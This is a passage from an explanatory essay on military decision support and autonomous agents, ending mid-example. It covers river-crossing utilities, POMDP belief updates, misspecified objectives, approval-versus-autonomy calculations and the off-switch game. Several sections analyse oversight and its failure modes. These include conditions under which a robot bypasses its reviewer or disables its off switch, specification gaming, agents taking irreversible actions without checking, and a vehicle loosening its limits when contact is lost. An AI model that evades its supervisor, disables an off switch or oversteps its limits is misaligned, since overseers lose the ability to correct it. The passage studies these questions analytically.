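Early programs often worked through a decision tree in the programmer's sense, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the far bank can bear a tank and whether enemy artillery is in range. Decision analysts use the same name for a diagram with a probability on each uncertain branch and a utility at each end, which is another form of the river table. The programmer's tree doesn't need probabilities or utilities. Someone who writes a rule rejecting any site within range of enemy artillery has decided that no advantage could justify the risk. But an officer can read such a rule and disagree with it. Park and colleagues list this openness as the main strength of rule-based systems, and the lack of it as a serious weakness of models that learn to go straight from raw data to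 an answer.

Deep Green came much closer to the full calculation. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, started the project in the late 2000s to help Army commanders keep planning during an operation. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, commanders were to sketch a plan on a screen and explain it aloud. A simulator called Blitzkrieg worked out what might follow from it. The Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess Deep Green Models Rapid Change for Combat Commanders* adds that the system would generate options for all sides and predict how likely each future was.

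A component called Crystal Ball managed the resulting graph of branching futures. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, it rated futures by likelihood, "value/utility" and flexibility, and dropped parts of the graph. It also identified futures for which the commander should prepare more options and gave notice of upcoming decisions. During an operation, reports from the Army's command systems would update it.

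Expected utility is calculated from likelihood and utility, without a separate term for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable because a commander can learn something later and still act on it. A unit waiting between the two crossing sites has this flexibility, and its advantage is the value of information, at most 20 points before subtracting the loss caused by the delay. A complete graph of futures would already include this advantage, so rating flexibility separately would count it twice. Crystal Ball's graph was incomplete by design, so a separate rating was a reasonable substitute.

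Dropping unlikely futures saves a lot of computing and is usually fairly safe. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, ignoring a future with a probability of 0.03 changes a plan's expected utility by at most 3 points. The error becomes serious when two plans have similar expected utilities or when the program drops many such futures, especially if most of them are disasters.

Deep Green mainly evaluated plans that people had drawn. DARPA acknowledged that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", but still intended to sponsor work on generating them. Armies have since become more interested in such tools. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese military requests for a model of battalion and company command decisions, and a French product, Anticipe, that combines machine learning with a wargaming tool. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report in *AI Decision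 Support Systems* that the US military already uses systems that present ranked courses of action. The US Air Force has also tested such tools against human planners.

Vendors seldom reveal what their products maximize. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory advertises that its Wolf Howl project will let commanders wargame strategies within a given "risk tolerance". A buyer would need to know how the software ranks plans. The risk setting is useful if the ranking is based on ground gained or enemy units destroyed, but it counts caution twice if the ranking is based on the commander's utilities, which already allow for risk.

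### What a language model's recommendation lacks

A commander can also describe the river to a large language model and ask where to cross. Current models can set up the table and do the arithmetic correctly if asked. But a plain answer, such as "cross in the south, because the reserve is probably in the north", contains no numerical probability, no utilities and no comparison with the other crossing. The staff can't tell from it whether the recommendation would change if the probability fell from 0.6 to 0.45. They can ask again with the new figure, but if the answer changes, they can't be sure whether the figure or the new wording caused it.

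Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve this. Probasco and colleagues cite evidence that language models make up justifications that fit the user's expectations and don't reflect how the model reached its answer, and that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The language-model experiments date from 2023, and today's models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens now. But the staff still has no independent way to confirm that a written reason produced the recommendation, because the reason is itself more output. In the river table, by contrast, anyone can change the 0.6 and see how the result changes.

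Language models are therefore safer in jobs whose results people can check. In the South Korean design, a model extracts tasks from a written order, and an officer can compare the list with the order. A model could also suggest probabilities and utilities for an ordinary program to combine. The staff could then examine those numbers, but they would still have to ask where the numbers came from.

Probasco and colleagues worry most about products that offer a language model as an all-purpose "battle buddy". In early demonstrations, one assistant might identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a remotely controlled vehicle. Such an assistant is harder to test than a tool with one job, such as calculating what a sniper can see from a hilltop, because developers cannot test every request an officer might type. Its conversational interface also encourages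 people to try a wide range of requests.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Most of the other limits that Probasco and colleagues describe concern the probabilities. A model can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War also changes habits, and an enemy may change them on purpose.

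The data may also be skewed before it reaches the model. A single sensor can flood the system with reports from one area, while units with bad radios send almost nothing. At the river, drones that spend most of their time over the northern site will find most of their vehicles there, and a program that doesn't correct for the uneven coverage could turn that into a 0.6 for the north. The data also depends on how well the enemy hides and whether it plants false evidence.

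Other events are too rare to provide enough data. There are vast numbers of weather records but at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from, and an enemy's best weapons are often few and hidden. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This works for missiles and ships, whose physics engineers understand and can test, but much less well for political decisions. Few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. Where data are scarce, CSET thinks traditional intelligence work can be more valuable, since analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

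More data can't remove all uncertainty. After thousands of tosses, a person can be very sure that a coin lands heads half the time and still not know how the next toss will land. An enemy can create this kind of uncertainty deliberately. If the enemy commander places the reserve by a secret coin toss, which is the best mixed strategy in the river game, no model of past behavior will predict the site with better than even odds. The drone could still find the reserve after the reserve has moved.

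The wording of a prediction also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives a "90% chance of an uprising" with one that shows unrest followed in 90 percent of the cases where certain indicators were present. The second is more useful because the user can ask how many cases there were and whether this country resembles them. It doesn't give the commander a probability to enter in the table, but the data may not have justified one.

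All five of their recommendations concern people and organizations. Commanders should set conditions for using a system and be able to withdraw it. Operators should train and qualify on the system, and units should be recertified often. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, and somebody should record failures so others can learn from them. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help a commander decide whether today's 0.6 should be 0.45.

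### Prediction, judgment and hidden values

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as the location of a reserve force. Judgment means specifying payoffs, which decision theory calls utilities. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes judgment more valuable, because the two are complements. An army that receives more predictions has to decide more often what they matter for.

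A machine can act on its own predictions when people can specify the judgment in advance, because one decision about payoffs can cover thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this mainly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. When goals are clear but data are poor, automation is dangerous because a weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence and planning usually have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines should share the work. In strategy and command, where data are poor and judgments are difficult, Goldfarb and Lindsay think people keep the advantage.

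Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that war may not supply the good data and clear judgment that commercial AI depends on. Lindsay adds in a later chapter that better prediction doesn't automatically make a military more effective.

Language models have blurred the division somewhat, since anyone can now ask one to propose payoffs. But when a model assigns a payoff of 70 to a southern crossing, it is predicting what the commander wants. That prediction can be wrong, just as the model can be wrong about where the reserve is, so the commander still has to accept or correct the figure.

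The division is also less clear than it seems, because many predictions already depend on value judgments. Suppose a program labels a vehicle "hostile" only when the probability is at least 0.8. That threshold is right if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, but it should be 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who sees only the labels accepts the programmer's view of which mistake is worse, probably without noticing. The South Korean design would also build in values, because its simulation models would learn partly from plans that officers had selected as optimal in earlier tactical discussions, and those selections depended on what the officers valued.

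Software that recommends an action has to assume something about values. "The reserve is in the north with probability 0.6" is a prediction, but "Cross in the south" also depends on how much the commander values each outcome. If *a* is the utility of crossing in the south when the reserve is in the north, and the other three utilities in the river table stay the same, south is better only if 0.6*a* + 16 is more than 48, which means that *a* must be more than about 53. The first commander, whose *a* is 70, should therefore follow the recommendation, while the hurried commander, whose *a* is 50, should reject it even if every prediction behind it is correct. A program could print this threshold next to its recommendation, so that each commander would know what assumption about values they were accepting by following it.

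## The decision problem an autonomous agent must solve

The designers of an autonomous agent must specify its utilities in advance and prepare it to make more than one decision. Planning software may only need to recommend where to cross, but an agent that controls the bridging units will have to choose again an hour later, in a situation that its first choice helped create.

### One choice after another

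The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Bellman's work of 1957. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe it with four parts:

- States, *s*, are the situations that may arise, such as "bridging units waiting, reserve in the north".
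- Actions, *a*, are the things the agent can do, such as crossing north, crossing south or waiting.
- Transition probabilities, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance of ending up in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*.
- Rewards, *R*(*s*, *a*), say how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*. They do the job of utilities, one step at a time.

A policy names an action for every state. The agent needs the policy that maximizes expected total reward:

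E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

This is the sum of the rewards at every step, averaged over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the number of steps is fixed, γ can be 1, and all rewards then count equally.

A program can find the best policy by working backwards. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the program picks the action with the highest one. For a state with *n* steps left, the value is:

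*V*(*s*, *n*) = the highest, over all actions *a*, of *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′, *n* − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The best action is the one with the highest total of immediate reward and average future value. This works only if the state includes everything about the past that still matters. If the bridging unit is low on fuel because it drove north yesterday, the state must include its fuel level.

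### Acting on beliefs

In this basic model the agent always knows the current state, but at the river it doesn't know where the reserve is. A version with hidden states, the partially observable Markov decision process, dates from 1965. It adds observations, *o*, and the probability *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) of making each one when action *a* has led to state *s*′. The agent acts on a belief, *b*, which is simply a probability for every state, like the staff's 0.6. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

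*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

In words, the agent works out how likely each state is after the action, multiplies that by how likely the observation would be in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent waits an hour for the drone that is right 80 percent of the time, and the reserve has a 10 percent chance of changing sites in that hour. Before the report arrives, the probability of a northern reserve has already slipped from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The drone then reports the reserve in the south:

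- North: 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116
- South: 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.336

The new probability that the reserve is in the north is 0.116 ÷ 0.452, or about 0.26. That is below 0.5, so the agent crosses north. If the drone had reported the reserve in the north, the probability would have risen to about 0.85 and the agent would have crossed south. Before the drone takes off, the plan to wait for its report has an expected utility of 68.4, minus the utility lost to an hour's delay. If the delay reduces utility by 5, waiting has an expected utility of 63.4, compared with 58 for crossing immediately.

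The agent needs no separate rule for reconnaissance. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model treats gathering information as an action like any other, so the agent compares the drone flight with the two crossings on the same scale. They also reject acting on the most likely state alone, which is roughly what the South Korean planning design does with enemy plans. An agent that treated the reserve as certainly in the north would have no reason to launch the drone.

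Beliefs also save memory. Ten drone reports can arrive in 1,024 sequences, but the agent only has to carry forward one probability. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), finding the best policy exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Practical programs approximate the best policy by examining a sample of beliefs or possible futures.

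The other difficulty is that Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model" of how the world works, which armies rarely have. Faster computers won't remove this difficulty.

### The village at the southern crossing

Suppose fighting at the southern site would wreck the village beside it. A commander who knew this would rate both southern outcomes 15 lower, at 55 and 25. The south then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 25 = 43, below the 48 for the north.

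The software still has the old values, so it recommends crossing in the south, which it scores at 58. The commander overrules it and crosses in the north. An autonomous agent with the same software and values crosses in the south. It carries out its policy correctly but leaves the commander 5 points worse off than necessary.

This could happen because the village is missing from the agent's data, or because the agent has it on the map but gets no reward for sparing it. Better reconnaissance can fix only the first problem, and only if the designers included a village among the possible states. An agent whose only states are "reserve in the north" and "reserve in the south" will divide all its probability between those two, however clear the photograph of the church. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point in a footnote. Even a robot that knew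 a person's utilities exactly could choose a disastrous course of action if it lacked "some key datum" that the person had.

The commander's advantage is narrower than it looks, though. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks somebody. Making the agent more intelligent doesn't change this. The same logic applies to a commander at a screen, who does better only because someone mentioned the village or because they once drove through it. An agent that received the same report might also have gone north.

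### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent keeps optimizing an objective that omits some of what its user values. In one example, the owner of a video site cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because these four compete for limited attention, the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. If each value is 5, the total is 20. An agent told to maximize only the first two can raise each of them to about 7.1 by letting the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.

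They prove that this happens generally when gains in any one thing eventually require giving up too much of another, and when the omitted things can fall far enough. If the omitted things can fall without limit, so can the overall result. An army that keeps rewarding an agent for speed and ground gained should therefore expect it to use up whatever the reward leaves out.

The proposed remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals to include whatever matters most at that moment. Improvement is guaranteed only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react.

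*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behavior stays safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and can pick the best of all possible policies, which is very different from a bridging unit's situation. Still, the result suggests that the short list of actions at the river is a safety feature, because an agent that can only cross or wait has few ways to exploit a bad objective.

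### Where an agent's aims are written down

In the river example, the reward is a table that anyone can read. Developers who use reinforcement learning also start from a stated reward. They let the agent try actions, usually in a simulation, and adjust it so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. They then deploy the resulting policy, which may not match the reward they had in mind.

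Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe two ways a reward can fail in military software. In specification gaming, the reward is slightly wrong, and the software learns to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. In goal misgeneralization, the reward suits the training cases but not the real ones. For example, software rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Their examples concern decision support, where an officer might question a target list full of trucks before an attack, whereas an autonomous agent would attack the trucks without that check.

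Agents built on large language models fit the same mathematics but have no such table. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the text it receives as the observation, and each complete reply as one action. The agent's aims come partly from training, in which people choose between pairs of answers or developers write down general principles, and partly from the task instructions, which leave a lot open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't say whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. The order "Get the battalion across by dawn" likewise sets no limit on harm to villages.

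This vagueness can help. A model trained on human writing may avoid a village even if nobody entered a penalty of 15 for it, which an agent with a handwritten reward would never do. But nobody can look up how much weight the model gives the village. If its effective penalty is only 5, the south still scores higher, 53 to 48. The staff could give the model many versions of the case and see where its choice changes, then use the results to estimate the weight for cases like the ones they tried.

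### Five differences between the designs

| | Decision support system | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| When values are fixed | When the commander chooses | Before the agent starts, or at the last update |
| Who revises the options | The staff and the commander | The agent, within the actions it has permission to take |
| Who notices that the model is wrong | Anyone who reads the advice and knows better | The agent, if its inputs contain a sign of the error |
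| Who decides to stop | The commander, by not giving the order | The agent, or a supervisor who can still reach it |
| What can be reversed | The recommendation, until somebody acts on it | The agent's beliefs, and some of its actions |

The village example shows why it matters when values are set. The two designs differ less in their lists of options than the table suggests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support also shapes the choice before a person sees it, and a language-model agent can write plans that nobody listed for it. Still, a commander can change the problem itself, for instance by asking headquarters for another day to evacuate the village, while an agent can do so only if somebody has given it that action.

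Zhao and colleagues tested whether language-model agents notice that their understanding of a situation is wrong. The tasks were civilian, such as canceling a flight for a customer when two bookings matched the name. In one version, the search showed only one booking but gave the number of matches as two. Of 36 earlier models, 23 canceled anyway in more than half of their runs. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second booking and never canceled. But when the search returned only the first booking and gave no count, the same three models canceled in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

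The newest models thus check very reliably when something prompts them to, and their remaining errors depend on what information their data sources provide. A map marked "civilian buildings not surveyed" might prompt a check for the village, as the count did for the booking. Such warnings can also make models too cautious. When the search added a note that other bookings might match, the three models mostly held back even if there was only one matching booking.

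Somewhat older models had more trouble stopping. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 81 percent of the tasks they should complete and 59 percent of those they should not. Pairs involving conflicting evidence were the hardest, with 28 percent right. When the problem emerged only during the work, in 74 percent of failures the agent had received the warning sign and carried on. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

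An agent that maximizes reward may lose some of it by obeying a supervisor's stop command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The agent should neither block the stop nor trigger it, and should otherwise carry out its task. Whether the agent gains by leaving the stop alone depends on the value of human approval.

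*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's information, which its operators can always roll back by deleting text, from its effects on the world, which they can undo only in part. Engineers who take down a pontoon bridge, for example, can't restore the village to what it was the day before. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by how well people can recover from them, and by default requires approval for the three that are hardest to undo. It also warns that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

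A commander's order is no easier to reverse than an agent's, but decision support allows a pause between the recommendation and the order, when a mistake wastes only time. Agents can lose that pause by acting in the wrong sequence. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models canceled a flight before detecting a contradiction in the rebooking instructions. When an agent asks only after an irreversible step, Zhu and Cai call this notification rather than control. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that agents usually proceed without recording their assumptions, which makes the mistake hard to trace.

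### The case for delegating anyway

These comparisons assume that a person is available to decide, but in war there may not be one. When a vehicle has lost contact, the realistic alternative to letting it decide is leaving it standing still under fire. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its military case for autonomy on this problem. Enemies jam radio links, so a machine that needs constant control is vulnerable. Fights can also move faster than a person can approve each step, and the number of machines per soldier is growing. Armies already delegate decisions to people routinely. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates.

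Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle proposes, prioritizes concealment over speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When dust starts to reveal the vehicle's position, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour while the vehicle is on it.

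This is a good task to delegate. The commander's objective covers nearly everything that matters on the trip, and there was still time to set the values shortly before departure. A wrong turn would probably add only minutes, although the patient might not have many to spare. The river crossing is a worse candidate because the objective can easily omit something major and the agent cannot undo the crossing.

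Speed therefore helps most when the objective leaves out little, as in shooting down an incoming missile over open sea. If the objective is missing a lot, speed works against the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, since people can't revise an objective faster than the agent acts on it.

Consistency is also an advantage. An agent doesn't get tired or frightened, and a fixed policy gives the same answer for the same belief, but this means it also repeats its mistakes. If a hundred agents at similar rivers all use values that omit a village, they all cross on the wrong side, whereas a hundred commanders would probably include some who had heard about the village. Language-model agents are less consistent than a fixed policy. Zhu and Cai note that an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 90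 percent per run, the probability of eight successes in a row is only 43 percent.

Lost communications are the strongest argument for delegating, but they don't require the agent to set aside its limits. A policy can treat the loss of the radio link as another state and specify in advance what to do in it. The commander in the story could have allowed a 10 percent detour without contact and ordered the vehicle to wait under cover beyond that. Hepworth and colleagues instead have the vehicle relax its constraints when the message fails, and they count this as disciplined initiative. That worked when the obstacle was a fallen tree, but an enemy who learned that the limits loosen whenever the link fails would have one more reason to jam it.

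## When human approval is worth its cost

Requiring human approval slows decisions even when communications aren't jammed. The person will sometimes reject a good recommendation, but will also catch some of the bad ones. A designer can therefore treat the choice between approval and autonomy as another decision problem, with its own probabilities and utilities.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

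Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed assigning the job of watching for failures to a person or a machine, whichever has the higher expected value. The expected value depends on how often each misses real failures, how often each raises false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

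Suppose a pontoon bridge may start to give way while vehicles cross. A missed failure costs 100, and stopping the traffic for nothing costs 5. A sergeant on the bank misses 20 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of safe crossings. A strain sensor misses only 5 percent but raises a false alarm in 10 percent. If the bridge starts to fail in 2 percent of crossings, the expected losses are:

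- Sergeant: 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.50
- Sensor: 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.59

The sergeant is a slightly better monitor than the sensor on a sound bridge. On a damaged bridge that starts to fail in 5 percent of crossings, the sensor is better, with losses of about 0.7 compared with 1.1 for the sergeant, although the accuracy of both is unchanged. An army that tested them only on a sound bridge could therefore choose the wrong monitor for a damaged one.

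### A rule for approval

Under an approval arrangement the machine recommends and the person accepts or rejects, so the calculation has to cover both of them. It needs six numbers:

- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong ones that the reviewer catches.
- *W* is the cost of acting on a wrong one.
- *f* is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects.
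- *M* is the cost of losing a right one.
- *c* is the cost of the delay for each recommendation.

A share *d* × *e* of all recommendations are wrong and caught, and each of these saves *W*. A share *f* × (1 − *e*) are right and rejected, and each of these costs *M*. Approval therefore pays when:

*d* × *e* × *W* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *M* + *c*

Suppose a machine is wrong one time in ten, acting on a wrong recommendation does 100 units of harm (*W*), and rejecting a good one does 10 (*M*). A reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and rejects 10 percent of the good recommendations. Per recommendation, the reviewer prevents 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6 units of harm and causes 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, a net reduction of 5.1 before counting the delay. If the delay does more than 5.1 units of harm, the machine should act without review. At the same rejection rate, a reviewer who catches fewer than 9 percent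 of the errors does more harm than good even if the review takes no time.

The rule compares approval only with letting the machine act unchecked, but an army can also leave the machine switched off. In this example, switching it off is better than letting it act unchecked, because right actions gain an average of 9 per recommendation and wrong ones lose 10. With the reviewer, the machine is worth 4.1 per recommendation before accounting for delay. The reviewer has to catch more than 19 percent of the errors for this arrangement to beat having no machine, compared with 9 percent to beat the unchecked machine.

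Better software weakens the case for approval. If the machine is wrong only one time in a hundred, the same reviewer saves 0.6 and loses 0.99, a net loss of 0.39 per recommendation. But if the stakes also rise, so that *W* is 1,000, review is back to a net saving of about 5. So it makes sense to require approval for actions that could do great or irreversible damage and to drop it for routine ones, even when the same software proposes both.

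At the river, an agent that had no information about the village left the commander 5 points worse off. If one crossing plan in ten has a flaw of that size, even a perfect reviewer saves only half a point per plan on average. An hour's delay that loses 5 points would far outweigh that saving. A human check at the river would therefore have to be justified by rarer and worse mistakes than this one.

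### When time is running out

The consequences of delay can also change while the reviewer is thinking. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical model of an engine alarm during takeoff. Below a certain speed the pilot should brake, and above it the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has a second or two to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and start to act. The alarm may be false, and a burst tire or a bird strike can look much like engine failure.

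Inagaki compared the expected losses and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. The pilot should decide well below the critical speed, and the computer should decide very close to it if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. Displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" helps the pilot, but in an experiment, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed back and forth between pilot and computer.

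Some military systems already include such a handover. An automatic system for combat aircraft warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. The Aegis air defense system on warships has one mode in which an operator must press the fire button and another in which it fires automatically, for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to act.

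A busy reviewer may not answer, and then the default applies. In the first example, silence loses 9 points with a human in the loop, because the right actions are not taken, and 10 with a human on the loop, because the wrong ones go ahead. The case for a veto is stronger when the machine makes fewer errors, and weaker when its errors do more harm, which favors requiring approval.

Whether human approval is worthwhile also depends on what the designer measures. Inagaki reports a simulation of a nuclear reactor emergency that compared waiting for approval, allowing a limited time for a veto, and acting first and informing the operator afterwards. The veto arrangement had the shortest expected completion time, but acting first put the least mental load on the operator.

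### Reviewers who share the machine's mistakes

In practice, *d* depends heavily on where the machine's errors come from, although the approval rule treats it as a fixed property of the reviewer. If an enemy decoy fools the drone and the reviewer checks the recommendation against the drone's pictures, the reviewer will probably approve the recommendation.

Suppose the reviewer catches 60 percent of the machine's own errors but none that come from data they both use. If half of all errors come from shared data, *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the saving from 5.1 to 2.1. If nine in ten do, *d* is 0.06 and the review does more harm than good. A second reviewer with the same skill would raise a 60 percent catch rate to 84 percent if they had independent information, but would only add delay if they relied on the same false data.

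Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled this problem for factories, cockpits and power plants. They treated the operator and the automatic alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold so that the alarm performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting isn't best for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can improve results a lot. Pairing the most accurate machine with the most careful reviewer may therefore still produce mediocre results.

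The value of human approval depends on workload because reviewers' attention is limited. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising AI agents stop looking closely at what they approve after enough requests. Suppose a hundred recommendations arrive in an hour and a tired reviewer catches 5 percent of the errors while rejecting 2 percent of the good recommendations. The review saves 0.32 points per recommendation, or 32 in total, but a delay that loses half a point per recommendation would turn that into a net loss. If the reviewer instead examines ten recommendations properly, picked at random, and lets the rest through, the saving is 51 points. Picking the ten with the highest stakes would save more.

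Reviewers also need practice, so asking for approval less often doesn't solve everything. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite her and collect evidence that heavy use of AI weakens the critical skills that oversight requires. Their remedies include rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses to the interface. These measures raise *c* but are meant to raise *d* by more.

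A reviewer may also see only what the machine displays. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although agents' reports can conceal failures. Such a reviewer can catch a contradiction in the plan, but can't notice that the plan omits a village without a separate way to observe the river, or at least a way to contact someone there.

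### The off-switch game

So far, the designer has decided whether the machine needs human approval. An agent that can bypass its supervisor in effect makes this choice itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when such an agent has an incentive to leave the supervisor in control. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose utility for a human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

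The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. Suppose, as in the approval example, it believes that the action's utility to the human, *U*, is 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected utility of −1, and switching off has a utility of 0. A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the robot should wait.

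Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with the drone at the river, this is because the human's choice carries information about *U*, and free information can't lower expected utility. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was a bad idea.

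Real supervisors make mistakes. With the reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of good proposals, waiting is still worth 4.1, so the robot still waits. If the robot becomes more confident and puts the probability of a bad action at 0.01, acting at once is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 8.51, so the robot should bypass the reviewer. The difference is the same 0.39 as before because the robot is now applying the approval rule to its own supervisor.

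When the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility *U*, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's real value. *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting for approval is more worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human is responsive, and less so when the robot has a strong prior opinion or the human overrides it often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

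The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it as uncertain as possible would make it useless, and the loss from extra doubt grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes a robot that is too unsure as inefficient, because it asks for approval too often.

The result depends on several other conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind it: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about them, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. An agent with a fixed reward for crossing the river meets none of these. Asking must also carry no penalty, and the human must be the only source of the information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there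 is another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that behavior alone doesn't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. If a commander vetoes a southern crossing, the agent could conclude that the commander values the village or has misread the map. To choose between these explanations, the agent needs an assumption that its designers have to supply.

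### What the supervisor can't see

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

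| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

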